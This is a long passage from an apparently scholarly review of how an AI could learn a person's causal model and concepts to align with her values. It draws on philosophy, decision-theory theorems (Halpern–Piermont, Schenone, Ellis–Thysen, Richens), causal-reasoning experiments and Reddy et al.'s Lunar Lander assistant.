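To find out what a person can control, an AI has to use its own causal concepts. It might work out, for example, that if her hand turned the knob, the heater would come on. If causal structure depends on a viewpoint, the AI is making this claim about her viewpoint from its own viewpoint. The proposal then seems circular, since the AI needs causal concepts to find the viewpoint that was supposed to determine which causal concepts it should use.

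Price's explanation of how people came to think in causal terms faces a related worry, that it already relies on those terms. He answers that the theorist may describe people's behaviour in causal terms, as long as the people themselves did not need those terms to get started. He imagines two early humans, Alice and Bob. Alice points at a tomato and grunts "red". We can say that the tomato produces a visual response in her, but neither she nor Bob needs the idea of a visual response to learn the word. In the same way, the AI can describe a person's actions in its own causal terms before it knows anything about that person's causal terms.

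This is enough to remove the logical circle, but it doesn't show that the AI will describe the person's viewpoint correctly. Price's theorist is a human being who shares most of his viewpoint with Alice, so he naturally describes her as pointing at a tomato. An AI might model the person's body with a variable for each muscle and conclude that she can set the tension in her forearm. That is true in a sense, but she sees herself as deciding whether to turn on the heater, and she may not know which muscles are involved. A translation also needs to be more accurate than an explanation of where a concept came from, because an error in the translation could lead the AI to pursue the wrong thing.

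The AI therefore needs some common ground with her. Ismael suggests that whatever stays the same across viewpoints can serve as a basis for communication. The person and the AI can both recognise that the knob has turned and the thermometer reading has risen, even if they describe these events differently. The AI can then test its guesses about her viewpoint. If she treats the heater as one of her options, she will probably reach for it when she is cold and be surprised if it doesn't respond. She can also tell the AI when it has misunderstood her. The AI still has to infer her viewpoint, and it may get it wrong.

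*Policy Alignment* raises a similar worry, that an AI acting on human beliefs still has to use its own beliefs to estimate them. Demski thinks this is less dangerous than the AI acting directly on its own beliefs. If the AI knows that people would strongly disagree with a plan, it will not carry it out. The approach fails when the AI estimates human probabilities and utilities badly. An AI that describes people in the wrong variables is likely to make bad estimates.

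*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a practical version of the problem. People who evaluate an AI's work on complex tasks may have false beliefs about what it did, so their feedback can misrepresent their values. The paper proposes modelling the evaluators' beliefs and interpreting their feedback accordingly, and characterises when their values would remain ambiguous even then. It tentatively proposes representing those beliefs using the internal representations of adapted foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. It is an empirical question whether those representations contain the human variables or replace them with others.

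### Which human viewpoint?

"The human's causal viewpoint" could mean one person's present model, a viewpoint that all humans share, or a viewpoint that people may revise.

One person's present model is the most definite of these, and it is close to what Demski's formula uses. But Ismael points out that an agent's viewpoint changes over time. At five o'clock a person can decide whether the heater will be on at six, but by seven she can no longer change whether it was. An anchor made of her options at a single moment would soon be out of date, so it would have to consist of more general abilities, such as being able to turn on the heater. Demski also acknowledges that human probabilities are probably incoherent, so the AI would have to decide which of a person's conflicting beliefs to use.

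The human's present model also gives no way to value things that it can't represent. Demski notes that an AI may base its actions on a large stream of data, parts of which no human could understand. He suggests that the AI could evaluate a compact description of its policy instead, but says it is unclear what would make such a description correct.

A shared human viewpoint would be more stable. It would include the direction of time and the scale at which human bodies sense and move things. It would also fit the reply about actual standards, which refers to "our" standards, not one person's. But that reply leaves "our" undefined. Ismael observes that whether something is invariant depends on which viewpoints we compare, so the shared part will usually shrink as we include more people. For example, some people can use a staircase to reach the next floor, but a wheelchair user can't. If we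 instead include everything that any human can do, the shared viewpoint will contain surgeons' and engineers' variables that most people have never heard of.

Features of our viewpoint are also hard to notice when everyone shares them. Ismael says that if everyone looked through rose-coloured glasses, people using common sense would suppose that the world was red, and comparing what they saw would not reveal the mistake. She relies on physics and the cognitive sciences to separate what the world contributes to our view of it from what we contribute.

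A revisable viewpoint would allow people's concepts to improve. Ismael illustrates how concepts mature with the example of children, who first think of parents as the grown-ups who put them to bed and feed them, and later acquire a biological concept of parenthood. For an adopted child, however, the two concepts pick out different people. If an AI transferred the child's love for her parents to the biological concept, it would attach that love to strangers. A revision can therefore improve a concept for science and still lose what somebody valued, so a revisable viewpoint needs a rule about which revisions a person's values should follow.

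The proposal also needs a rule about who may cause the revisions. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a forum post, argues that human goals are under-determined and open to manipulation. It is very hard to find a principled difference between changing someone's goals by informing her and changing them by manipulating her. An AI that teaches a person about humidity and wall temperature may change what she wants from a warm room, and the AI chooses what to tell her. Under Demski's approach, her existing beliefs would determine which new sources to trust. That gives her some control, but it makes the result depend on the beliefs she started with.

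People may also differ from one another in what they can control and in the concepts they use. Suppose two flatmates share a heated room, and one can use the heater while the other can only open the window. If both understand that the heater warms the room, this difference in control will cause little trouble. But suppose also that one of them has asthma and thinks of dryness as separate from warmth, while the other has never noticed dryness. The AI could translate each flatmate's values from that flatmate's own viewpoint, but it would then have two utility functions on its own model and no instructions for weighing them when they conflict.

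A compromise that used only the viewpoint the flatmates share would disadvantage the one with asthma. Dryness is a variable only for that flatmate, so the shared model would leave it out. The AI could then dry the air to any degree, even if this harmed that flatmate.

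## Theorems on recovering a person's causal model from choices

An AI must know the causal structure of a person's model to preserve it. One way to learn that structure is to study her choices. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences among bets obey certain axioms, she chooses as if she assigned probabilities to events and utilities to outcomes, and her preferences reveal both. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) extends this kind of result to causal models.

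### Preferences over interventions

Halpern and Piermont start with variables that each have finitely many values. Some are exogenous, meaning their values come from outside the model, and the rest are endogenous. A context is one assignment of values to all the exogenous variables.

The person ranks actions. The simplest actions set one or more endogenous variables, as in do(H = 1). Others are conditional, such as "if the room is cold, do(H = 1), otherwise do nothing". Suppose she has a causal model M, a probability p(c) for each context c, and a utility U for each complete assignment of values to the variables. The expected utility of an action A is then

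Σ_c p(c) U(M(A, c))

where M(A, c) is the assignment that M predicts if she performs A in context c. Halpern and Piermont ask which rankings of actions could come from a calculation like this, and give five axioms:

- **Cancellation.** Suppose two lists of actions call for the same interventions, the same number of times, in every situation. Then she can't favour one list over the other item by item. For example, "heat if it is freezing" and "heat if it is not freezing" together call for the same interventions as "always heat" and "never heat". If she likes "heat if it is freezing" at least as much as "always heat", she must like "never heat" at least as much as "heat if it is not freezing".
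- **Model uniqueness.** For each context, she regards at most one assignment of the endogenous variables as possible.
- **Definiteness.** After any intervention, every variable that she did not set takes some value.
- **Centeredness.** Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
- **Recursivity.** No variable affects itself through a circle of causes.

Their main theorem states that her ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if some M, p and U exist such that she prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher expected utility.

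### The indifference test

Definiteness, centeredness and recursivity concern what she believes an intervention would do, but the theorem starts only from her preferences. Halpern and Piermont use a test to connect her preferences to these beliefs.

Suppose it is a freezing day, the heater is off (H = 0) and the room is cold (W = 0). Compare do(H = 1), which turns on the heater, with do(H = 1, W = 1), which turns on the heater and also makes the room warm by a separate intervention. If she is indifferent between them, Halpern and Piermont read her as believing that H = 1 brings about W = 1. If the heater warms the room anyway, the extra intervention adds nothing. In symbols, with s for the complete description of the situation and ∼ for indifference:

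(if s then do(H = 1)) ∼ (if s then do(H = 1, W = 1))

To illustrate the test, suppose a warm room adds 10 to her utility and running the heater subtracts 3, so that U = 10W − 3H. She believes that on a freezing day the room is warm if the heater is on and cold if it is off.

| Action | What she expects | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| do(H = 1) | heater on, room warm | 7 |
| do(H = 1, W = 1) | heater on, room warm | 7 |
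| do(H = 1, W = 0) | heater on, room cold | −3 |
| do(W = 1) | heater off, room warm | 10 |

She is indifferent between do(H = 1) and do(H = 1, W = 1), and she likes do(H = 1, W = 0) less. The test therefore gives W = 1 as the effect of the heater and rules out W = 0. If she thought the heater was broken, she would expect do(H = 1) to leave her with a cold room and a bill, so she would prefer do(H = 1, W = 1).

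The test also shows the direction of influence. She expects do(W = 1) to leave the heater off, an outcome worth 10. Turning the heater on too would lower the value to 7, so she is not indifferent to adding H = 1. She therefore does not believe that warming the room turns on the heater.

### Variables she does not care about

Suppose we add the thermometer reading, R, which she doesn't care about for its own sake. Her utility is still 10W − 3H, so do(H = 1), do(H = 1, R = high) and do(H = 1, R = low) all have utility 7. Under the test, turning on the heater therefore counts as bringing about both a high reading and a low one.

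Halpern and Piermont point out that a causal model can still fit her preferences despite such indifference, but more than one may fit. In one model, the reading depends on the room's temperature, while in another it depends on the weather outside and the heater has no effect on it. The two models agree whenever the heater is off. Her conditional choices can therefore show that she expects a high reading on mild days, but not whether she expects the heater to raise it.

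This is a problem for anchoring, because the AI was supposed to recognise warmth partly by its effect on the thermometer, which matters to her only as evidence. Sequences of choices might reveal more. For example, her opinion of the plan "turn on the heater, then open the window if the reading is high" depends on whether she thinks the heater will raise the reading. But Halpern and Piermont prove theorems only for single decisions and leave sequences to future work.

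To get a unique model, they strengthen definiteness. Strong definiteness requires that exactly one value of each variable passes the test after any intervention, in every situation she considers possible. They state that this is necessary and sufficient for her preferences to determine the causal model in every context she considers possible. The condition is very demanding because, even when an intervention fixes all the other variables, she must not be indifferent between the value she expects the remaining variable to take and any other value. For example, she would have to care about the thermometer reading itself.

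The claim that strong definiteness is necessary appears too strong. Suppose the example has no thermometer and heating is free, so that U = 10W. After do(W = 1), she doesn't mind whether the heater is on or off, so both values of H pass the test and strong definiteness fails. Yet only one causal model fits her preferences. She prefers do(H = 1) to do(H = 0), so the heater must affect the warmth, and since the models contain no cycles, the warmth can't affect the heater.

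The same example is an exception to the main theorem. She maximises expected utility with an ordinary causal model, but Halpern and Piermont's definition counts the warmth as affecting the heater, only because she stops caring about the heater once the room is warm. Since the heater also affects the warmth, her preferences violate recursivity. Their proofs still support the implications an AI would rely on most. If her preferences satisfy the five axioms, some causal model fits them, and if they also satisfy strong definiteness, only one does.

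The exception helps with anchoring. Few people care about the position of a heater knob for its own sake, but an AI could still learn what someone thinks the knob does, because the knob affects something she values.

### What the theorem takes as given

In the theorem, the modeller chooses the variables and asks for the person's preferences over interventions on them. The theorem does not show how to find the variables the person thinks in. If an AI chose air temperature, wall temperature and humidity, it would learn the person's preferences over interventions on those, and any model it recovered would be in the AI's terms. A person and an AI are most likely to differ in their choice of variables, so the theorem leaves out a large part of what is needed for anchoring.

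The modeller also decides which variables are exogenous. Halpern and Piermont say that this depends on the situation. The interest rate should be endogenous for the Federal Reserve, which sets it, but is perhaps best treated as exogenous for a company deciding whether to borrow. This is close to Price's distinction between options and fixtures, so part of the person's causal viewpoint is an assumption of the theorem.

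Model uniqueness requires the person to be certain of her equations. Someone who thinks the heater may be broken violates this requirement, unless the modeller adds an exogenous variable for whether the heater works. This is easy once someone thinks of it, but an AI may not know what she is unsure about.

The theorem also requires her preferences over interventions that nobody can perform. She can turn on the heater, but she can't set the warmth separately while the heater runs, and she can't keep the room cold without changing anything else. An AI that watches her will never see her choose between do(H = 1) and do(H = 1, W = 1), so it would have to ask her. Experiments would have to test whether real people answer as the axioms require. Someone with what Woodward calls a fully causal viewpoint can at least understand the question, because she can think about changes that no agent makes.

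### Betting on the effects of a policy

A person who doesn't care about a thermometer's reading may still care about winning a bet on it. *Causality* (Schenone, 2017) proposes a theory in which a decision maker chooses a policy that sets some of the variables, then bets money on the others. If she would bet on a high reading after someone turns on the heater, but not after someone turns it off, she believes that the heater affects the reading.

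Schenone separates direct causes from indirect ones by holding everything else fixed. Suppose a policy fixes the warmth of the room. If switching the heater no longer changes her bets on the thermometer reading, the heater is not a direct cause of the reading for her. If changing the warmth with the heater setting fixed does change her bets, the warmth is a direct cause for her. Her bets can therefore reveal the chain from heater to warmth to thermometer, which the indifference test missed.

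The bets also distinguish observing something from making it happen. Schenone imagines an econometrician, Alex, who can bet on whether Mr Kane earns more than $100,000 a year. Alex might bet on it after learning that Kane chose to go to college, but against it after forcing him to go, because only a free choice would be evidence of Kane's ability.

Three axioms connect causes with the person's beliefs. First, there are no circles of causes. Second, the direct causes of a variable always carry some information about it that she can't get from its other causes. Third, if neither of two variables directly causes the other, learning one gives her no information about the other once she knows the direct causes of both. Given some background assumptions, Schenone proves that her preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when a graph with arrows from cause to effect represents her beliefs under every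 policy, and that there is only one such graph.

A fourth axiom says, roughly, that once she knows the values of all a variable's direct causes, it makes no difference whether she observed those values or someone set them. Her beliefs after an intervention then follow Pearl's rules, and one can calculate them from her beliefs about the undisturbed world.

The background assumptions are substantial. The list of variables must include every common cause that could mislead her, although one entry may stand for "something unknown". She must also give every combination of values a nonzero probability, so she can't believe that the thermometer is perfectly accurate. Halpern and Piermont let her be certain that it is. Schenone's axioms are rules for how an econometrician's statistical model should treat causes, and he sets aside whether people follow them.

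Bets are also less useful for latent variables, because someone has to settle them. If a bet on warmth pays out according to the thermometer, she is betting on the reading. Nobody could settle a bet on whether a friend who vanished ten years ago is happy. Bets for money also reveal only what she believes about the warmth, not how much she values it, so an AI would have to learn her utilities another way.

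### Choosing after seeing data

A person can also reveal her causal model by how she interprets data. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (Ellis and Thysen, 2022) studies someone who sees a dataset, uses a fixed causal graph to predict what each available action would do, and most often chooses the action with the best predicted outcome.

Their example is a doctor who treats Alzheimer's disease. Patients may have plaques or tangles, two kinds of protein deposit in the brain, and a drug reduces plaque. In a simulated dataset of 80 patients, 50% of those without plaque are healthy, compared with 40% of those with plaque. The comparison reverses if we separate the patients by tangles:

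| | Healthy without plaque | Healthy with plaque |
|---|---|---|
| No tangles | 60% | 70% |
| Tangles | 20% | 30% |
| All patients | 50% | 40% |

If the doctor thinks plaque causes tangles, she compares the overall figures and prescribes the drug. If she thinks tangles influence both plaque and health, she compares patients within each row. Half the patients have tangles, so she predicts that 40% would be healthy without plaque and 50% with it, and she doesn't prescribe the drug. Her data and her goal are the same in both cases, so her choice reveals which of the two causal models she holds.

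An analyst can learn more by varying the data. If the doctor has no preference among the treatments whenever plaque is unrelated to every other variable in the dataset, whatever the other correlations are, then every route from treatment to health in her model goes through plaque. Ellis and Thysen prove that a finite number of carefully constructed datasets is enough to find everything that choices of this kind can reveal.

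Her choices reveal only part of her causal graph. They reveal the confounders, such as tangles for the doctor who thinks they come first, and the shortest routes by which she thinks her action or a confounder affects the outcome. A doctor who thinks plaque harms health both directly and by producing tangles will choose exactly as she would if she thought it harmed health only directly. Her choices also don't depend on anything she believes the outcome causes. If the outcome is the warmth of a room, her choices again don't reveal that the thermometer reading is in her graph.

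Ellis and Thysen also assume that the person cares about a single outcome and never changes her graph, whatever data she sees. Their method does not require her to consider impossible interventions, which makes it more practical than the indifference test. But an AI that used it would have to show her many datasets, most of them invented, and tell her that those are hypothetical to avoid deceiving her.

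The recovered graph may also contain errors that her own behaviour produced. Ellis and Thysen show that when the data come from her past choices, she can mistake a correlation those choices created for a causal effect. Her belief then influences her next choices, which may make the belief look right.

### Watching behaviour alone

In ordinary life, an AI would mostly see what a person does, without being able to vary her bets or her data. Some recent theorems suggest that behaviour alone can reveal a lot. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of up to n steps. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that one can work out from the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another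 given state. The error in this estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is one half, n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.11.

The method gives the agent either-or goals. A maintenance robot might have to either fix a machine or find an engineer and report the fault, and its first action shows which it is more likely to achieve. Many such choices reveal the probabilities. The goals must extend beyond immediate results, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's policy reveals nothing useful about its model if the agent pursues only immediate results.

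Nobody can give a person every possible goal and record what she does. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment, which leaves out latent variables such as warmth. Most importantly, the method works because an agent that succeeds at so many tasks must have a nearly correct model, so the method recovers facts about the environment, which an AI could perhaps learn better by itself. Anchoring requires the AI to know how the person represents the world, including where her model differs from its own.

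The method also requires knowing the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues contrast it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour and a known world model. An AI that has just met someone knows neither their goals nor their world model. Inferring both is hard because either a belief or a value could explain the same behaviour, as in Demski's example of the person who ignores evidence against love. Halpern and Piermont can recover both only because they use preferences over every possible intervention, which contain far more information than a record of someone's behaviour.

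*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents a related theorem by Richens and Everitt. If an agent responds nearly optimally to every local change in how its environment works, its responses determine an approximate causal model of that environment. The model becomes exact as the agent's responses become optimal. The survey contrasts such an agent with a thermostat, which holds its set temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. The theorem covers only the part of the environment that matters to the agent's utility, the same restriction that hid the thermometer reading. It also requires the agent's responses to a great many changes, but most people's heaters and windows work the same way for years.

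Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can conclude from fewer environments. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly what each one does to its patients' blood pressure and health. Someone then wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular value. The paper constructs two world models that agree completely about the original patients. Both give the second treatment a 60% chance of a good result and the first a 40% chance. With blood pressure fixed, one model gives the second treatment an 80% chance and the first 20%, while the other gives the second 40% and the first 80%. An observer therefore can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it would choose for the new patients.

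The mathematics does not depend on the agent being an AI, so it also applies when the agent is a person and an AI is watching her. She may manage her heater perfectly every winter without her behaviour showing what she would expect if the AI began to control the humidity. But an AI would most need to consult her model for new interventions like this.

Bellot and colleagues also have positive results, which give exact conditions under which an observer can rule out some of the agent's future decisions. Ruling out decisions is easier when an intervention sets a variable to a value that was already common in the observed environment, and when the observer has seen the agent in several environments where experimenters changed different things. But if the agent learns only that some mechanism has changed, and not how, the observer can't use its past behaviour to rule out any decision.

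Some beliefs remain hidden even in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour is always compatible with the belief that a person would have fared equally well if they had belonged to a different group, and also with beliefs far from it. These results assume that the observer knows the agent's utility and that the agent is right about the effects of its own decisions. A person may be wrong about those effects, and the AI is still trying to learn her utility, so her behaviour will usually reveal less.

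Behaviour can also mislead an observer when an agent fails to act on what it believes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines 200 attempts by a language model, gpt-oss-20b, to navigate a simple grid. In three of the failures, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. An observer who saw only the moves would have concluded that it thought the way was open. These cases show why an AI should ask a person what she believes as well as watch what she does, though three selected cases from one language model don't show how often people fail to act on their beliefs.

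## Experiments on how people represent the effects of their actions

Anchoring works only if a person has a causal model that an AI can find, and if that model stays mostly the same across questions. The theorems about choices assume that people's preferences obey strict axioms. Psychologists have asked the more basic question of whether ordinary people reason with causal models at all. They mainly test whether people draw different conclusions when they observe an event than when they cause it themselves.

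### Separating seeing from doing

Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, gave each of 238 undergraduates one of two short puzzles. In the causal version, A causes B and C, B and C each cause D, and D has occurred. The students had to say whether A would have occurred if B had not. A must have occurred, because nothing else in the puzzle explains D. Under Pearl's rules, supposing that B did not occur means setting B from outside, which cuts its link to A and so gives no reason to doubt A. Among students given the causal version, 79% said A would still have occurred. The other version replaced the causal statements with "if … then" statements, which logically imply that A is false if B is. Only 36% of the students given that version said A would still be true.

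Small changes in wording altered the answers. Another experiment, with 78 students, described rocketships in which component A causes component B to operate. When asked to suppose that B "were not operating", 68% said that A would still operate. When asked to suppose that something prevented B from operating, 89% did. Almost nobody in either group thought that B would operate without A, so the students had understood which component was the cause. The first wording is ambiguous, since B might have stopped because A failed. Students who said that A would not operate may have had a good causal model and taken the question to be about an observation. An AI that asks a person what would happen if her heater were off should therefore say whether someone has switched it off.

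Sloman and Lagnado (2005) later extended the result to causes that work only most of the time. According to *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005), participants learned that A usually causes B, that B usually causes C, and that A and C had happened. When they then considered the absence of B, they were more likely to think that A had still happened if someone had prevented B than if they heard only that B did not happen.

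Waldmann and Hagmayer also asked for numerical estimates. In one experiment, 48 students at the University of Göttingen read about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees. One group learned that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan, and the other that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan. Both groups studied the same records of 20 animals, in which high levels of one substance usually went with high levels of the others. The students then estimated how many of 20 new animals would have high xanthan, given what a doctor had either found out about their sonin or done to it.

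Suppose pixin is the common cause. It is high in half the animals, and each of its effects is high with probability 0.9 when pixin is high and 0.1 when it is normal. If the doctor finds high sonin, pixin is high with probability 0.9, so the chance of high xanthan is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or about 16 animals in 20. But if the doctor raises the sonin with an injection, the sonin level gives no information about pixin, so the chance of high xanthan is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, or 10 animals in 20. In the chain, raising sonin does raise xanthan, so the estimate should be the same whether the doctor finds high sonin or raises it.

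| What the doctor did | Common cause: correct | Common cause: mean answer | Chain: correct | Chain: mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found high sonin | 16 | 14.8 | 16 | 13.7 |
| Raised sonin | 10 | 9.0 | 16 | 14.0 |
| Found normal sonin | 4 | 3.3 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Lowered sonin | 10 | 6.3 | 4 | 3.1 |

The students had only read records, but most of their average answers about interventions they had never seen were close to correct. They reasoned like the person in the heated room, who knows that closing her hand around the thermometer won't make the room feel warmer.

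A similar experiment with 50 students used five substances, two of which, histamine and sonin, had always risen and fallen together in the records. In the group for whom histamine did not cause sonin, students estimated on average that 17.4 of 20 animals would have high sonin after the doctor found high histamine, and 8.5 after the doctor raised histamine. The correct answers were 20 and 10. A further experiment with 32 students varied how common the shared cause was, and Waldmann and Hagmayer report that people used both the frequencies they had learned and the causal structure.

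Individual answers varied widely around these averages. The answers that averaged 8.5 had a standard deviation of 6.6 on a scale from 0 to 20, so many students were far from the correct answer of 10. An AI that serves one person needs that person's model, which it can't get from even an accurate average.

The students also had the causal diagram in front of them. The experiments therefore show that people can use a causal model they are given, but not that each person already has one for an AI to find. Waldmann and Hagmayer mention earlier studies in which learners had to work out the causal structure themselves. Those learners did somewhat better when they could intervene than when they could only watch, but still far from perfectly.

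People seem to apply the same distinction to their own decisions. Hagmayer and Sloman report four experiments in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009). In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure behind a decision, not the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated choices and interventions similarly. Price expects a deliberating agent to reason this way.

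Hagmayer and Sloman also discuss cases where people don't think this way, including self-deception. A man might avoid the doctor because healthy people rarely go, and then feel healthier. He treats his choice as evidence that he is healthy, even though it can't improve his health. An AI that assumed his choices always follow his causal beliefs might conclude that he thinks doctors make people ill.

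### Where people break the rules

The largest error in the table comes from lowering sonin when pixin is the common cause. The students answered 6.3 on average instead of 10, as if they took the low level the doctor had produced as partial evidence of low pixin. The error was larger in the experiment with five substances, where the two groups averaged 4.8 and 3.6 instead of 10. Some participants explained that pushing one substance below its normal level might push another below normal too. They had never seen an animal with a level below normal, so part of the error may come from the question being unfamiliar.

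Other errors are harder to dismiss. In a 2014 review, *Reasoning About Causal Relationships*, the psychologists Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie compared people's judgements in many experiments to the results of causal model calculations. People's estimates usually moved in the right direction, but often responded too little to the details of the model. People also gave weight to a distant cause when a nearer one made it irrelevant. In the heated room, the heater affects the thermometer only by warming the air, so someone who already knows how warm the room is should expect the same reading whether the heater is on or off. People often give the heater some weight anyway. In experiments published in 2016, Rottman and Hastie again found persistent violations of what causal models require, even though participants had first watched many cases of the system.

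Such a person breaks one of Schenone's axioms, so his theorem would not assign her a causal graph. But she may suspect that the heater is close enough to warm the thermometer directly. Her answers would then fit a graph with one more arrow than the experimenter drew. An AI should consider this possibility before it concludes that she has no consistent model or tries to correct her.

The order of questions matters too. *Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) studied backtracking, which means revising one's beliefs about the causes of an event when asked to imagine the event differently. Participants were more likely to backtrack when explicitly asked to consider the causes, and most did not backtrack when asked directly about effects. For example, someone asked to imagine a cold room might first think about why it is cold and decide that the heater must have failed.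 If she is asked straight away what a cold room would do to her plants, she may not revise her belief about the heater.

This is a problem for the proposal that an AI should ask people about interventions they can't perform. The indifference test depends on answers about setting the warmth separately from the heater. A person might treat the warmth as evidence about the heater in one conversation but not in another. The AI could reduce the problem by describing the intervention explicitly and asking in several ways. If the person's answers still vary, the AI has no basis for choosing one of them as the person's model.

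### Models made for the task

People may also build a new model for each problem. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, suggest that people make deliberate decisions using simplified causal models and imagined interventions. Someone deciding whether to turn on the heater may think about the heater, the warmth and the bill, and leave out everything else she knows about the house.

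In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho and Abel (2021) propose that a person saves effort by choosing what to represent before searching for a plan. She forms a simplified version of the task, called a construal, and computes her plan from that. A good construal leaves out as much as possible but still produces a plan that works in the full task. Standard accounts instead assume that she has a complete, fixed representation of the task and saves effort by using shortcuts during the search. In experiments using mazes with many obstacles, participants were more aware of the obstacles that mattered for their plans.

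People may build a construal as they think instead of completing it first. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that begins by simulating what will happen. The simulated events determine where it looks next. When it finds an object that could affect those events, it adds the object to its representation and continues the simulation. It makes useful predictions while representing only a small share of the objects in a scene. If people plan this way, what a person represents depends partly on what she has already imagined.

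Maze experiments are weak evidence of how people represent love, health or a friend's happiness, because a maze's obstacles are all visible and the goal takes a few seconds to reach. But if people simplify even a maze, they probably simplify much more when they plan how to heat their home for the winter.

The danger for anchoring is that an AI will mistake a person's construal for everything she cares about. The person with the heater may care a lot about her dry throat but leave humidity out of her plans, because turning a knob or opening a window hardly affects it. An AI that recovered only her planning model might dry the air severely to make the room feel right at a lower cost.

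A stable anchor would have to be the knowledge and abilities she uses to form her construals. She knows what dry air feels like and could include it in a construal if the AI mentioned it. Her construals could therefore change from hour to hour while this knowledge stayed the same. But the experiments provide only indirect evidence that the knowledge is stable. Waldmann and Hagmayer's students answered from a booklet about substances they had never heard of, so their answers are weak evidence of how long a person's ordinary causal beliefs last.

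### Inferring concepts and values together

If a person plans with a simplified model, her behaviour can mislead an observer about her values. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, show that in inverse reinforcement learning, an observer who ignores differences in concepts can make systematic errors about values, which more observations of the same kind may not correct. They propose inferring the person's concepts and values together.

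A small example shows why this can make a large difference. A visitor in a cold room puts on his coat and doesn't turn on the heater, a flat panel that he may not have recognised as one. Beforehand, an AI assigned a probability of 0.8 to his preferring a warmer room and 0.5 to his having recognised the heater. Suppose he would leave the heater off one time in ten if he wanted a warmer room and had recognised it, and always otherwise.

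If the AI takes it for granted that he recognised the heater, the probability that he wants a warmer room falls to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.29

If the AI also considers that he may not have recognised it, the chance of his leaving it off while wanting warmth is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, and the probability becomes

(0.8 × 0.55) / (0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2) ≈ 0.69

The same behaviour thus leads one AI to leave him in the cold and the other to offer him heat.

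Rane and colleagues also report experiments in which participants interpreting someone's intentional actions took account of the concepts that person was using, consistent with their model. This is encouraging for anchoring because it suggests that one agent can often infer another's viewpoint from outside. However, both agents in the experiments already had a human viewpoint, which an AI may not share.

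Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues later argued more generally, in *Concept Alignment* (2024), that humans and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. This supports starting a translation from the person's own variables. But in joint inference, the AI can choose only among the concepts it considers. In the example, the AI had to suspect in advance that the visitor might not recognise the heater. If it didn't know that people can think of a room as "stuffy", it could not work out from his coat that stuffiness was what bothered him.

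### A lander that follows the player's intentions

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) built a system that uses a person's mistaken model of a computer game's physics to help them play it. In the game, Lunar Lander, the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most beginners crash. Methods for inferring a person's goal usually treat bad moves as random slips or the result of known biases. Reddy and colleagues instead assumed that the moves would have been nearly right if the game's physics had been what the player believed.

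They describe the player's beliefs by T(s′ | s, a), the probability she gives to reaching state s′ if she takes action a in state s. Her goal is a reward function R. A score Q(s, a) measures how good the action seems to her, counting everything she expects to follow:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T

V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Here V(s) is a summary of how good her options are in state s, and γ sets how much later rewards count. She doesn't always take the action with the highest score, but she takes better-looking actions more often. The probability that she takes action a is

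exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that T is the true physics and searches for R. Reddy and colleagues first give the player tasks for which they already know R, and search for the T that makes her recorded moves most probable while keeping the equations for Q satisfied. They can then use this T to interpret her behaviour when her goal is unknown.

Even when the player's goal is known, many versions of T can fit their behaviour. With just one task, the belief that every action leads straight to the best available state could explain any behaviour. Using several tasks with different goals rules out this explanation, because the same beliefs have to fit the player's behaviour in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T to outcomes that some action could actually produce, which works best when the player's errors are the same everywhere.

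The system then helps her without knowing which landing site she wants. When she presses a button, it uses T to work out where she expects the lander to go. It then performs the action whose real outcome comes closest to that expectation:

the action a that minimises D(T(s′ | s, her action) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that de Blanc used to compare two models. Here it compares what the player thinks one button will do with what another button really does.

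Reddy and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated users whose mistaken beliefs they had chosen, so they could check its answers. One simulated user kept overshooting a target because the user steered a point as if the arrow keys set its velocity, when they really set its acceleration. The algorithm correctly found that this user ignored inertia and believed the keys controlled velocity directly. In a separate test on a grid with scrambled direction buttons, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn users' goals, but it succeeded once it used the beliefs the algorithm had recovered.

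The same test included a variant of an earlier method that infers goals and beliefs together. It did better than chance but much worse than first learning the beliefs from tasks with known goals. This is a reason for caution about joint inference of the kind that Rane and colleagues recommend, although a test of one earlier method on one small grid doesn't show how well newer ones would work. Where possible, an AI should watch people do things whose purpose it already knows, or ask them what they are trying to do.

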